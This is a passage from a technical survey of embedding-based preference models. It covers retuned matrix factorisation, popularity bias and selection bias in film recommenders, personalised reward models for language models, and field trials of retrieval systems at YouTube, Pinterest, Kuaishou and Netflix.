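Matrix factorisation had also been poorly tuned. During the Netflix Prize, teams kept rerunning the plain version, and its published leaderboard error fell from 0.9094 in 2007 to 0.8985. Koren got about as large a gain by raising the dimension from 20 to 200. Rendle and colleagues argue that academic publishing offers little reward for this kind of work. The table shows the results after they and others later retuned matrix factorisation on five data sets.

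| Data set and measure | Matrix factorisation as first reported | After tuning | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 10M, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| MovieLens 20M, recall in top 20 | 36.0% | 39.5% | 41.4% |
| Million Song, recall in top 20 | 21.1% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens 1M, hidden film in top 10 | 71.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Pinterest, hidden item in top 10 | 87.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

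On MovieLens 10M, tuning older methods gained more than the 0.019 by which newly published methods had improved from 2013 to 2017. The small standard deviations reported with many of the earlier results measure how much repeated runs of the same set-up vary, not how good the set-up is. The newer methods might also improve with more tuning, so the dispute doesn't prove that neural methods are worse. It shows that many of the published comparisons had not established that they were better.

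Some of the comparisons also used unequal dimensions. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, by Ohsaka and Togashi, cites one in which neural autoencoders had 600 dimensions and matrix factorisation had 200. Such an autoencoder turns a person's history into a vector and scores each item by an inner product plus an offset, so it is an inner-product model, like matrix factorisation. If it does better in such a comparison, the reason may be its extra dimensions rather than its neural network.

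### Learned similarity functions

Neural collaborative filtering replaces the inner product with a small neural network that computes the score from the user and item vectors. Because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, it should be able to do at least as well as an inner product. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiments that had made the method popular, with 16 to 192 dimensions. The inner product beat the network on both data sets at every dimension. A hybrid of the two methods won only one comparison, by 73.0 to 72.9 percent, even though its developers had chosen its best training round using the test results.

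The network's flexibility seems to be part of the problem, because the network has to learn from data what the inner product provides from the start. When Rendle and colleagues trained networks to imitate an inner product, the networks had to be large and needed a lot of data to reach high accuracy, unless the dimension d was small. The best theoretical guarantee they knew of requires on the order of d⁴/ε² training steps for an error of ε.

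The original experiments also tested an inner product with a learned weight on each coordinate. It did much worse than the plain inner product and didn't improve with dimension. Both can express exactly the same tables, but the weighted version had no penalty on its weights. Halving all the vectors and multiplying the weights by four leaves every prediction unchanged while cutting the penalty on the vectors to a quarter. Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small, and extra dimensions then lead to overfitting.

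In these experiments, each method ranked one hidden item per person against 100 random items, which is much easier than searching a catalogue. A film that beats 91 of 100 random films counts as a top-ten hit, but it might rank around 1.8 millionth among 20 million films. The comparison is fair to both methods, but it is weak evidence of which would fill Ana's first page better.

Since then, the 2021 study has confirmed that well-tuned inner-product models can match or beat many more complex ones. Large services still use inner-product models, as the 2025 study of Yandex's music service illustrates. One reason is speed, since a service can search an index for the highest inner products, but with a learned similarity function it generally has to run the network separately for each item.

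### Popularity and variety

A one-dimensional inner-product model can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. On typical data, one of them roughly orders items by popularity, and nearly every user receives that ranking. Ohsaka and Togashi tested how much of this effect remains in larger models by training models with 64 to 4,096 dimensions on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song Dataset, and with 8 to 512 on Epinions.

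On all three data sets, the models with the fewest dimensions recommended much more popular items, especially at the top of the list. Adding dimensions didn't always reduce this skew. On MovieLens, it was smallest with 512 dimensions, while accuracy levelled off at 1,024. On MovieLens and Epinions, models with more dimensions could also achieve better coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's list, and spread recommendations more evenly across items. Some pairs of models had almost the same recall but very different coverage, so a developer who looks only at recall could pick a small model without noticing that it never recommends much of the catalogue.

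They then simulated a service that learns from its own recommendations. The simulation starts with half of each person's history and hides the rest. In each round, it trains a model, recommends 50 new items to each person, and adds those that appear in the hidden half to the training data. Models with more dimensions uncovered more of the hidden data, and the difference was largest when measured per item. With 64 dimensions, the model for songs collected a fair amount of data from most listeners, but on only a small share of the songs. For films, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better afterwards. A standard experiment covers only the first round, so its results would have wrongly favored the model with 64 dimensions.

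Ohsaka and Togashi also prove that a model can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different top-K lists. This bound can't explain the simulation's results, because with K = 50 and d = 64 it equals n⁵⁰, which is more than the number of possible lists. They give a separate theoretical argument for the popularity bias. The simulation is limited because people in it accept only items they had chosen in reality, often with the help of an earlier recommender or a popularity chart.

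### Dimensional collapse

A model with 2,000 dimensions may not use all of them. In dimensional collapse, the trained vectors vary almost entirely along a few directions. One way to measure this is the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each singular value's share of their total. If 50 singular values are equal, the effective rank is 50. If five of them share 90 percent of the total equally and the other 45 share the rest, it is only 8.6.

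The penalty can cause this by itself. If every cell of the table is known, the matrix-factorisation objective with penalty λ lowers each singular value by λ and sets those smaller than λ to zero. For example, with λ = 2, the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 become 8, 4, 1 and 0. The model then makes the same predictions whether its vectors have three dimensions or three thousand. When most cells are empty, the calculation is more complicated, but the penalty has a similar effect. This helps explain why thousands of dimensions need not cause overfitting, and why comparing dimensions at one fixed penalty can mislead. The penalty removes the weakest patterns first. Some are noise, but others may be real tastes that few people share, such as the opera dimension described earlier.

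Studies of text models suggest that concentration isn't always harmful. Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, cite evidence that language models that perform well often have internal vectors concentrated along a few directions. In their own tests on text-embedding models, a combination of many geometric measures predicted search quality better than single measures such as effective rank. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to check whether a recommender has lost minority tastes, but doesn't prove that the recommender has lost them.

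### Selection bias

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they tend to choose films they expect to like. The average rating in MovieLens 32M is about 3.5 stars, and Salako suggests that people mainly rate films they enjoyed. People who rate a film also differ from those who don't.

Koren describes a sign of this in the Netflix data. A film's average rating depended on how many films the person rated that day. Accounting for this in a model without user or film vectors lowered its error from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's. Koren suggests that people who rate many films at once do so from memory, long after watching them. Those who loved a film remember and rate it, while those who disliked it have forgotten it. For a notoriously bad film, the reverse happens. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits his finding that most of the gain disappears once the model includes vectors,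 which already capture who tends to like which film.

An invented example shows how much selective viewing can distort average ratings and measured error. Suppose Ana would give 5 stars to 100 of 1,000 films and 2 stars to the other 900, so her true average is 2.3. She watches half of the films she would give 5 stars and one in twenty of the others, and rates everything she watches. Her record contains 50 fives and 45 twos, with an average of 3.6. A model that predicts her 5-star ratings exactly but overrates every other film by one star has an RMSE of 0.69 on this record and 0.95 on all 1,000 films.

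Assigning films at random would remove the bias. If researchers had Ana watch and rate 50 films drawn at random from the 1,000, about five would be favourites and her average rating would be close to 2.3. The difference between this average and the one in her ordinary record would measure the bias. However, people would have to spend time watching films they wouldn't have chosen. A random sample from 20 million films would also be mostly obscure ones, so it would reveal little about how well a model ranks Ana's favourites.

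Weighting the ratings takes fewer resources. If the service knows how likely Ana was to watch each film, it can divide each rating's weight by that probability. Each of her 50 fives then counts twice and each of her 45 twos counts twenty times, which gives 100 fives and 900 twos, the correct proportions. In practice the service has to estimate the probabilities, and ratings of films she was very unlikely to watch get enormous weights. A rating of a film with a one-in-a-million chance would count a million times, so a single odd rating could determine the result.

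### Films that nobody was offered

Ana's record has no ratings of films she had no chance of seeing, such as those the service never showed her or those that didn't exist yet, so weighting her ratings can't correct for the missing ones. Rating tests leave such films out, and ranking tests count them as mistakes if the model recommends them. Salako's most precise model had a precision of 4.3 percent, so nearly 96 percent of its recommendations counted as mistakes. Most of these were probably films the users had never rated, and some may have been excellent suggestions.

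This favours models that resemble whatever led people to the films. If a service has always promoted popular films, its records contain many views of popular films, and a new model scores well by recommending them again. Smucker and Chamani's study of MovieLens users is consistent with this, since a list of the most-rated films did much better when tested against held-out ratings than against what people said they wanted to watch. More data from the same service would make such a test more precise without removing the bias, because the only way to learn whether Ana would like a film that nobody has offered her is to show it to her.

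## Studies in which people judge texts instead of films

A film service can store a vector for each of its 20 million films, but a language model has too many possible replies for that. Its replies are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), typically drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. A model of people's preferences among texts therefore has to compute each text's vector as needed.

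### Reward models as embeddings

Developers of language models do this with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which replies people prefer. It resembles the item tower of a two-tower network. The network turns a prompt and a reply into a vector e, and the inner product with a weight vector v gives the score:

r = v · e(prompt, reply).

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, computes 4,096 numbers for each reply. To train such a model, developers ask people to choose between pairs of replies to the same prompt, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the network and the weights to those choices. They can then train the language model to write replies with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also have the language model write several replies and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Either way, the reward model only has to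 score replies that a language model has written.

The weight vector v acts as a user vector, but everyone shares it, so the model can't represent disagreements between people. To fit 4,096 weights for Ana alone, she might have to compare thousands of pairs of replies. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons by giving everyone the same K components. Each component scores a reply, for example on detail or humour, and a person's own score is a weighted sum of the component scores. This is the inner-product model again, with the K component scores as the reply's vector and the K weights as the person's, so the table of scores has rank at most K. For a new person, the developer fits only the K weights.

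### PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an ideal-point model and an inner-product model. Each describes a person by K non-negative weights that add up to 1.

In the ideal-point version, PAL-A, the weights mix K prototype points into one ideal point, a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K. A shared network f maps replies and ideal points into a common space, and the person prefers the reply with the smaller squared distance ‖f(reply) − f(a)‖². In the inner-product version, PAL-B, the weights mix the outputs of K shared networks that take the prompt as input, so the person's vector can change with the prompt. A reply's score is the inner product of this vector with f(reply). Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of their own model, because its score is also a weighted sum of K shared functions.

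The argument that a new person needs few answers applies to PAL-A when f is linear. The model is then the shared-distance model that Canal and colleagues applied to colour preferences, with the further restriction that every ideal point is a mixture of the prototypes. Once the distance and the prototypes are known, a new person adds only K unknown weights instead of d coordinates. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the extra prediction error for new people is at most

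√((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where N is the number of people in the training data and m is the number of answers from each person. The second term shrinks as the new person answers more questions, so the number of answers needed is of order K. The first term comes from errors in the shared parts. For text vectors with 768 entries, it falls below 1 only when N is above about 590,000. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound gives no guarantee for smaller groups.

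The main experiment trained on data from ten people about pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier study had replaced these people's actual choices with labels from a rule under which a majority of them always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Chen and colleagues relabelled the choices of 31 new people in the same way, randomly assigning 70 percent of them to prefer longer summaries. The table shows how often each method predicted these labels.

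| Method | Ten people in training | New people, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, training the whole network | 93% | 92% |
| PAL-A, training the whole network | 90% | 73% |
| PAL-B, keeping the language model fixed | 80% | 75% |
| P-DPO, an earlier personal method | 91% | 55% |
| One model for everyone | 59% | 55% |

The gap between PAL-B and P-DPO is large for new people partly because P-DPO treats them all alike. A single number per person, positive for those who prefer long summaries and negative for those who prefer short ones, could express all these labels. The experiment shows that PAL-B can detect a planted preference from ten answers, but it does not show that real tastes in text have few dimensions.

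PAL's other tests have similar limits. In one, Chen and colleagues took recorded choices between computer-generated images and added colour filters, so that one group appeared to prefer reddish images and the other bluish ones. PAL-B predicted 95.2 percent of the choices, against 75.4 percent for a model without personal weights. On the original choices, which real people had made, PAL-B slightly outperformed a much larger model (70.0 against 68.0 percent), but with K = 1, which treats everyone as having the same preferences. They chose this setting because the raters had followed strict instructions, which may have hidden their own tastes.

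### Other personal reward models

Several papers use the same idea but learn the shared part or the weights differently. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns the shared features from people's rankings, so raters don't have to explain what they like. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits a new person's weights by logistic regression and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next pair of replies, much like the adaptive queries for films. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also uses the softmax formula to allow a choice among more than two options.

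*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the low-rank assumption to the network's parameters instead of the scores. Each person's reward model differs from the starting model by a product BWᵢ, where everyone shares the matrix B and each person has their own Wᵢ. Because the network is nonlinear, the table of scores need not have low rank. The model is therefore more flexible, but it has to learn a matrix for each person instead of a few weights.

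Researchers can also choose the dimensions themselves. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 90 dimensions from psychological theories, earlier research and the interest tags of social networks. A person can be positive, negative or neutral on each. They then built over 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit discussions. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each dimension, and the researchers treated one reply as preferred and another as rejected. They report an average accuracy gain of 17 percent on four benchmarks. But the Reddit users hadn't chosen between the two replies, so the data reflect what a language model infers about their tastes. Accuracy was also low with little data. With two earlier interactions per person, it was 54 percent, compared with 51 percent for baselines with 16 interactions and 50 percent for guessing.

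### A test of personal weights on real choices

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal weights help predict what real people choose. They split each person's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero gives everyone the same reward model, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

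The researchers tested the new model on Community Alignment, a collection of choices between chatbot replies, using 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. It predicted 67 percent of the held-out choices, compared with 64 percent for a pretrained reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed the new model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't improve predictions for the people with the most data either, or when the researchers removed the penalty on them. The researchers also fitted weights for 60 new people from 5 to 50 pairs each. These weights never predicted choices better than the average weights did, and with five pairs they were 1.2 percentage points worse. On PRISM, a data set of value-laden conversations with people from 75 countries, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's weights.

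A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on planted preferences. For 60 invented people who disagreed about 37 percent of the pairs, personal weights predicted 91 percent of choices, while shared weights predicted 52 percent. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM text vectors, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with the same amount of data per person.

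The method can therefore find strong preferences of the kind it assumes, but it may miss preferences that are weaker or depend on the topic. The text vectors may also cause approximation error. They came from a reward model with a single score for everyone, and training may have removed features on which people differ but which don't affect the average preference.

Eldagla and colleagues also ran LoRe on the same data. With five or more components, it overfitted severely, fitting 99.5 percent of its training choices but predicting only about 61 percent of held-out choices, fewer than the pretrained model did. Bose and colleagues had published higher accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues report that Bose's group has since said in private correspondence that a bug in preparing the data affected those numbers.

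LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which also limits what it can express. With one component, it must rank replies in the same order for everyone, so it predicted only 51 percent of the invented people's choices. The new model allows negative weights and predicted 89 percent with one component. LoRe needed two components to match this, because one can reward what the other penalises.

### The claim that 21 categories cover 89 percent of preferences

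Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories, selected from nearly 5,000 preferences, capture over 89 percent of the variation across individuals. This figure does not measure how much of the difference in people's tastes a few weights per person could describe.

They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. They kept 18,319 choices, leaving out ties, longer conversations and languages other than English. Then they proceeded as follows:

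1. The language model GPT-4o read each question, both replies and the person's choice, and listed likely reasons for the choice. This produced 4,469 different phrases, such as "conciseness".
2. GPT-4o grouped similar phrases in batches until 230 categories remained.
3. The researchers kept the categories that applied to at least 1 percent of the choices, which left 21.

The 21 categories contain over 89 percent of the 4,469 phrases, although a caption in the paper applies the percentage to the original data set instead. In either case, the percentage does not measure how much people differ from one another. If everybody wanted only clear and accurate replies, a few categories would cover all the phrases even though people had identical preferences. The most common categories do describe such qualities. GPT-4o gave clarity as a reason for 48 percent of the choices, thoroughness for 39 percent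 and accuracy for 29 percent. Counting phrases also gives more weight to reasons that can be worded in many ways. Engagement accounts for 237 phrases and conciseness for only 28, although conciseness explains more choices (15 against 11 percent).

Fifty paid raters then checked the reasons for 20 choices each. They saw the question, both replies and the original person's choice, and selected likely reasons from a list. They picked the reason GPT-4o had given for that choice over 70 percent of the time, and "other reasons" 8.35 percent of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover over 90 percent of real preferences. But the raters were explaining a stranger's choice, and all the specific reasons on the list came from GPT-4o, so their answers show only that the reasons are plausible and can't establish that they caused the choice.

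To measure how people differ, researchers would need many choices from each person and a test of whether 21 personal weights predict held-out choices better than shared ones. Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of test with learned components and found no improvement.

The categories are still useful for describing replies. Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the choices in one category at a time, which produced a significant improvement for nearly 40 percent of the categories. Training on the conciseness choices shortened replies by 60 percent.

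### Semantic and preferential similarity

Another way to locate a person in the embedding is to ask for an opinion in their own words and turn it into a vector. This could solve the cold-start problem, since new people wouldn't have to compare anything first. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe explain in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) why ordinary text vectors work poorly for this purpose. Developers train them for semantic similarity, so texts on the same topic lie close together. Predicting agreement requires preferential similarity, where a person's vector is close to the statements they would endorse.

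In one example, a participant writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A second statement says, in nearly the same words, that it should be illegal because religion does have a place there. A third supports the participant's view in different words. Sentence-T5-XL, a standard embedding model, places the opposing statement closer to the original (cosine similarity 0.87) than the supporting one (0.82).

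Blair and colleagues used data from 1,462 people who had written opinions and rated other statements in online discussions of topics such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. For each pair of statements that a person had rated differently, they checked whether the preferred one was closer to the person's own text. Sentence-T5-XL was right 65.2 percent of the time. To test whether it was relying on wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite participants' opinions into 875 hard cases like the example above. Accuracy fell to 48.3 percent, and another widely used model scored only 6.3 percent. Similar wording had helped in the real discussions only because people who agree often use similar words.

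The training method uses this conflict between wording and opinion. A language model writes five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues. GPT-4o then rewrites a sample of these opinions, once to express the same view in different words and once to express the opposite view in nearly the same words. Training adjusts the embedding model so that the original is more similar to the rewrite that shares its view than to the one that shares its wording.

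To explain why this works, Blair and colleagues write the difference between the two similarities as

preference part + λ × wording part,

where λ = 1 for ordinary cosine similarity. In the training examples, the wording part favours the wrong statement on average, so any λ from 0 up to 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. They stop training early, because continuing could make λ negative and teach the model to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

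Accuracy on the hard cases rose from 48.3 to 80.0 percent, but only from 65.2 to 68.6 percent on real judgements. The result on real judgements is better evidence about people, since GPT-4o wrote the hard cases and nobody voted on them. The change also varied by topic, with accuracy rising from 56.4 to 68.4 percent on Brexit but falling from 69.2 to 61.9 percent on universal basic income.

Votes on the topic itself helped much more. Blair and colleagues left the original text vectors unchanged and used the ideal-point model to learn a projection to 20 dimensions for each discussion. This predicted 77.6 percent of real judgements. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 dimensions, and around 50 labelled comparisons were enough to outperform the specially trained model. An inner-product version did equally well on real judgements (77.9 percent) but worse on the hard cases (73.3 against 81.1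 percent). The original vectors therefore contained much of the information about people's views, but cosine similarity gave too much weight to everything else. Unlike those of Eldagla and colleagues, these results concern contested political questions, on which people can be expected to differ more than on the quality of a chatbot's reply.

### Preference dimensions with names

Like the coordinates of film vectors, the dimensions in these models usually have no meaning of their own. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start with names and then find the matching directions among the text vectors. Their method has five steps:

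1. Select pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Have a language model write reasons for choosing each option.
3. Have it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
4. Have it compare pairs of options on each dimension, and convert the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.
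5. Use regression to find the direction in the 4,096-dimensional text vectors that best predicts each dimension's scores.

A person's preferences are then one weight per named dimension. The model can put its guesses into words, and the person can correct them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people saw pairs of films from a set of 100 MovieLens films and chose which they would rather watch at that moment. Everyone made 20 choices, and both experiments used ten dimensions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group only made choices. The second also saw three guesses about their preferences after each choice and could confirm or remove each one. The third could change each guess on a five-level scale,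 which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points, compared with ten random directions for the first group and with the named dimensions without feedback for the other two.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
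| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. These results use settings chosen after the sessions, because the original settings gave the feedback too much weight. The researchers chose the new settings using data from some participants and measured accuracy on others, which guards against overfitting, but a new application would need its own pilot study. Feedback helped most after only a few choices, and its advantage shrank as the number of choices grew.

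Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the options' text vectors vary most, found by principal component analysis, a standard method of reducing dimensions. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, the names made the model easier to understand but no more accurate.

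The named dimensions accounted for about 15 percent of the variation among the text vectors in both experiments, roughly half as much as the principal components. They still predicted people's choices at least as well as the principal components did, because much of what distinguishes two texts has no effect on which one people prefer. For chatbot replies, 15 named dimensions accounted for 6 percent of the variation, but the researchers didn't test how well those dimensions predict people's choices.

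Participants also compared summaries of their preferences with and without the feedback. On average, every group preferred the version with feedback, including the film group whose confirmations hadn't improved accuracy. People can therefore prefer one description of their taste over another even when it doesn't predict their choices any better.

### Recruited judges and actual users

Researchers who ask people directly can test predictions about options that nobody has chosen before. Bose and colleagues note that with recorded data, researchers can't ask the original people about newly written replies. Researchers often use another language model as the judge instead, which tends to favour majority tastes. Wojtowicz and colleagues could ask their participants whether new predictions were right.

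The answers are still stated preferences. Participants said which film they would rather watch but didn't have to watch it, and someone who picks a serious drama in a survey might choose a comedy in the evening. Each person's 20 choices also came from a set of 100 films, so the experiment can't show whether ten dimensions would be enough to find the best films among 20 million.

The participants may also differ from a service's users. Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, while a film service's subscribers choose films for themselves and often with other people. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask their own questions, but more than a third of the conversations that Vodrahalli and colleagues analysed were about engineering, technology or computer science, where people care more about accuracy than humour. Instructions can also make judges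 more alike than users are. Chen and colleagues warn that raters who follow a strict rubric give answers that reflect the rubric instead of their own preferences. They add that a few people often supply most of the data, so even a large collection of judgements may reveal little about how tastes differ.

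## Field trials in deployed recommender systems

Large services usually use embeddings to cut the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a step called retrieval, and then rank those candidates with a larger model. In field trials of either step, companies randomly assign users to the new version or a control group.

### Retrieval followed by ranking

A 2016 paper by Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's recommender, which used one neural network to select candidate videos and another to rank them. It was split this way mainly to cope with the enormous number of videos, according to *Two-Stage Session-based Recommendations with Candidate Rank Embeddings* (2019). Each video in the model's vocabulary had its own learned vector. Videos outside it all got a vector of zeros, according to *Telepath* (2017), so the model could not tell new videos apart.

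Most current systems still select candidates first and then rank them. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest cuts millions of items to fewer than 3,000 candidates. At the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, the ranking model in *UniFormer* (2026) scores 512 candidates per request. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* reports that most users who follow a recommendation on Netflix's homepage choose from an even smaller set, the first five titles in the first five rows.

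Retrieval has to return many candidates because vectors alone seldom identify the next choice. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a book recommender with tens of millions of titles, about the size of the running example. Even after engineers had spent four working weeks tuning its vectors by hand, the six books nearest to a customer's purchase included that customer's next purchase only 3.8 percent of the time.

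A ranking model can be more accurate than a two-tower network because it processes the person and the film together, whereas the two-tower network computes their vectors separately. The ranking model can move down a film whose vectors gave it too high a score, but it cannot add one that retrieval missed.

In the earlier example with 20 million predictions, Ana lost 0.43 stars when the service recommended the film with the highest prediction. Suppose the service instead retrieves the 500 films with the highest predictions, and a perfect ranking model picks the best of them. About one time in three, the 500 films don't include her favourite, but they do include others she likes almost as much, so her average loss falls to about 0.03 stars. With 3,000 candidates, her favourite is left out about one time in eight.

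The loss is this small only because the errors are independent. If the vectors underrate every opera recording by one star and her favourite recording is an opera, that recording has about a one in 500 chance of reaching the ranking model. A second stage can correct scattered errors, but it cannot correct an error that puts a whole genre below the cutoff.

Companies can measure the effect of retrieval by changing it while keeping the ranking model fixed. LinkedIn did this with the vectors it uses to recommend people to premium members. *PAIR* (2026) reports that new 1,024-dimensional vectors raised the click rate by 7.5 percent. Offline tests had shown a larger improvement, and the paper attributes the difference to the ranking model and product rules applied after retrieval. In a two-week test at Snap, *EGR* (2026) added a new source of candidate advertisements while keeping the total number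 of candidates fixed. The click rate rose by 0.23 percent and the conversion rate by 2.91 percent.

Li and colleagues at Pinterest tested a system that retrieves two to three times as many items as it needs, scores them with a light ranking model and passes on the same number of candidates as before. People saved 0.95 percent more of the items recommended for their boards and opened 0.91 percent more push notifications. Some items just below the old retrieval cutoff were apparently better than some above it.

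### Several vectors per person

A single vector can represent two unrelated interests only by a compromise, as in the case of a family that shares an account. On Pinterest, Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests*, found that a person's main interests crowded the smaller ones out of the results. An earlier Pinterest system, *PinnerSage* (2020), had grouped each person's past actions into clusters and represented each cluster by the vector of one central item. Fan and colleagues instead do the clustering inside the user tower:

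1. Pick an item at random from the person's history as the first cluster centre.
2. Add the item that is least similar to the centres chosen so far, and repeat until there are seven.
3. Assign every item to its most similar centre, recompute each centre from its items, and repeat a few times.
4. Turn each centre into a user vector.

For each item a person engaged with, training uses only the user vector that gives that item the highest score. Otherwise a cooking video would also pull the person's gardening vector toward cooking. When someone opens the app, the service runs a separate nearest-neighbour search for each vector. Larger clusters get more candidates, and the service merges the lists by taking items from each in turn. The service also adds as many as five vectors for topics the person follows.

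The whole framework raised saves from the home feed by 1.09 percent and saves across the site by 0.48 percent. The number of different interests people regularly acted on rose by 0.81 percent. Fan and colleagues kept the total number of candidates about the same as with a single vector, so the gains didn't come from retrieving more candidates. Retrieval became slower, with 90th-percentile latency rising from 150 to 205 milliseconds.

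Using seven clusters raised saves by 0.86 percent, while using four lowered them by 0.15 percent and using two lowered them by 0.53 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that a small number of clusters fails to cover major interests. Offline tests would not have revealed all of these differences. On recorded data, the two-cluster version had the same hit rate, 17.6 percent, as a seven-cluster version with a simpler choice of starting centres, but the latter raised saves by 0.37 percent in the live test.

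The topic vectors are most useful for people with short histories. Compared with an older method that looked items up by topic, they raised saves by 0.56 percent overall and by 1.13 percent among less active people. Only 3.2 percent of the candidates from the topic vectors also came from the clusters.

### Vectors computed from recent behaviour

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of a person's history, whereas a sequence model uses that order to compute a vector for what the person is likely to want next. The sequence model is usually a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

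In a one-week test on 10 percent of Kuaishou's users, *KuaiFormer* (2024) raised watch time by 0.13 to 0.41 percent, depending on the part of the app. Pinterest's *PinRec* (2025) uses a sequence model to generate several vectors per person. The model adds each vector to the person's history, as if it were an item they had just chosen, before generating the next. *PinRec* then merges nearly identical vectors, because they would retrieve the same items. Engineers can also have the model generate vectors that lead to a particular action. When they reserved more of the candidates for likely saves and fewer for likely clicks, people saved more of the items that *PinRec* supplied and clicked on fewer.

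Adding vectors to a system that already uses several may improve it only slightly. *RecGPT* (2024) generated six vectors per person at Kuaishou and compared them with an earlier method that also used more than one. Comments rose by 0.77 percent over five days, but watch time rose by only 0.017 percent, well below the roughly 0.1 percent that *KuaiFormer* treats as significant at Kuaishou.

Recent behaviour is less useful if the service is slow to use it. To save computation, many services store a person's vector or candidate list and reuse it for hours. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, measured the effect of this delay at Netflix, whose model computes 4,096 numbers and reduces them to 512 before scoring titles. They replayed recorded behaviour with increasing delays. For tasks that depend on what someone is currently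 watching, accuracy fell by 31 percent after 24 hours and 41 percent after 48. For tasks that depend on long-term taste, accuracy never changed by more than 4 percent.

A model trained to predict the very next title may predict one that the person has already finished by the time the service uses the prediction. Xu and colleagues trained their model to predict several future titles, giving more weight to the earlier ones. This improved accuracy by 22 to 28 percent with a 48-hour delay, but reduced it on two of the three types of task with no delay. They also compared small and large models on a million users in a week-long shadow evaluation, which scores a model's predictions without testing how its recommendations change behaviour.

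### Short codes in place of nearest-neighbour search

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recommend videos on YouTube without searching for nearby vectors. YouTube gives each video a short code and trains a language model to generate the code of the next video a person will watch.

Each video's code comes from its content. Suppose a video's content vector is (3.2, 0.9), and the closest entry in a first list of typical vectors is number 7, which is (3, 0). Subtracting that entry leaves (0.2, 0.9). The closest entry to this remainder in a second list is number 2, which is (0, 1), so the video's code begins with 7, 2. Videos with similar content tend to have codes that start the same way. YouTube's first list has 2,048 entries and each later list has half as many as the one before, so three numbers would be enough for about a billion codes. Training also pushes videos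 that people often watch together toward similar codes.

The language model reads the videos the person recently watched, written as codes and text, and generates the new code one number at a time. At each step it keeps the most promising partial codes. Because the probabilities for the second number depend on the first, the final scores don't have to come from one inner product, so the dimension bounds for a single user vector no longer apply. Fewer than 5 percent of the generated codes match no video.

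YouTube's catalogue holds billions of videos. In the live experiment, He and colleagues added the generated candidates to the existing ones. The control group got the same number of extra candidates from the best existing retrieval model, which stores a separate vector for each of its roughly ten million items. For long videos, views rose by 0.80 percent and the click rate by 0.76 percent. For Shorts, YouTube's short videos, views rose by 0.39 percent and the click rate by 4.96 percent.

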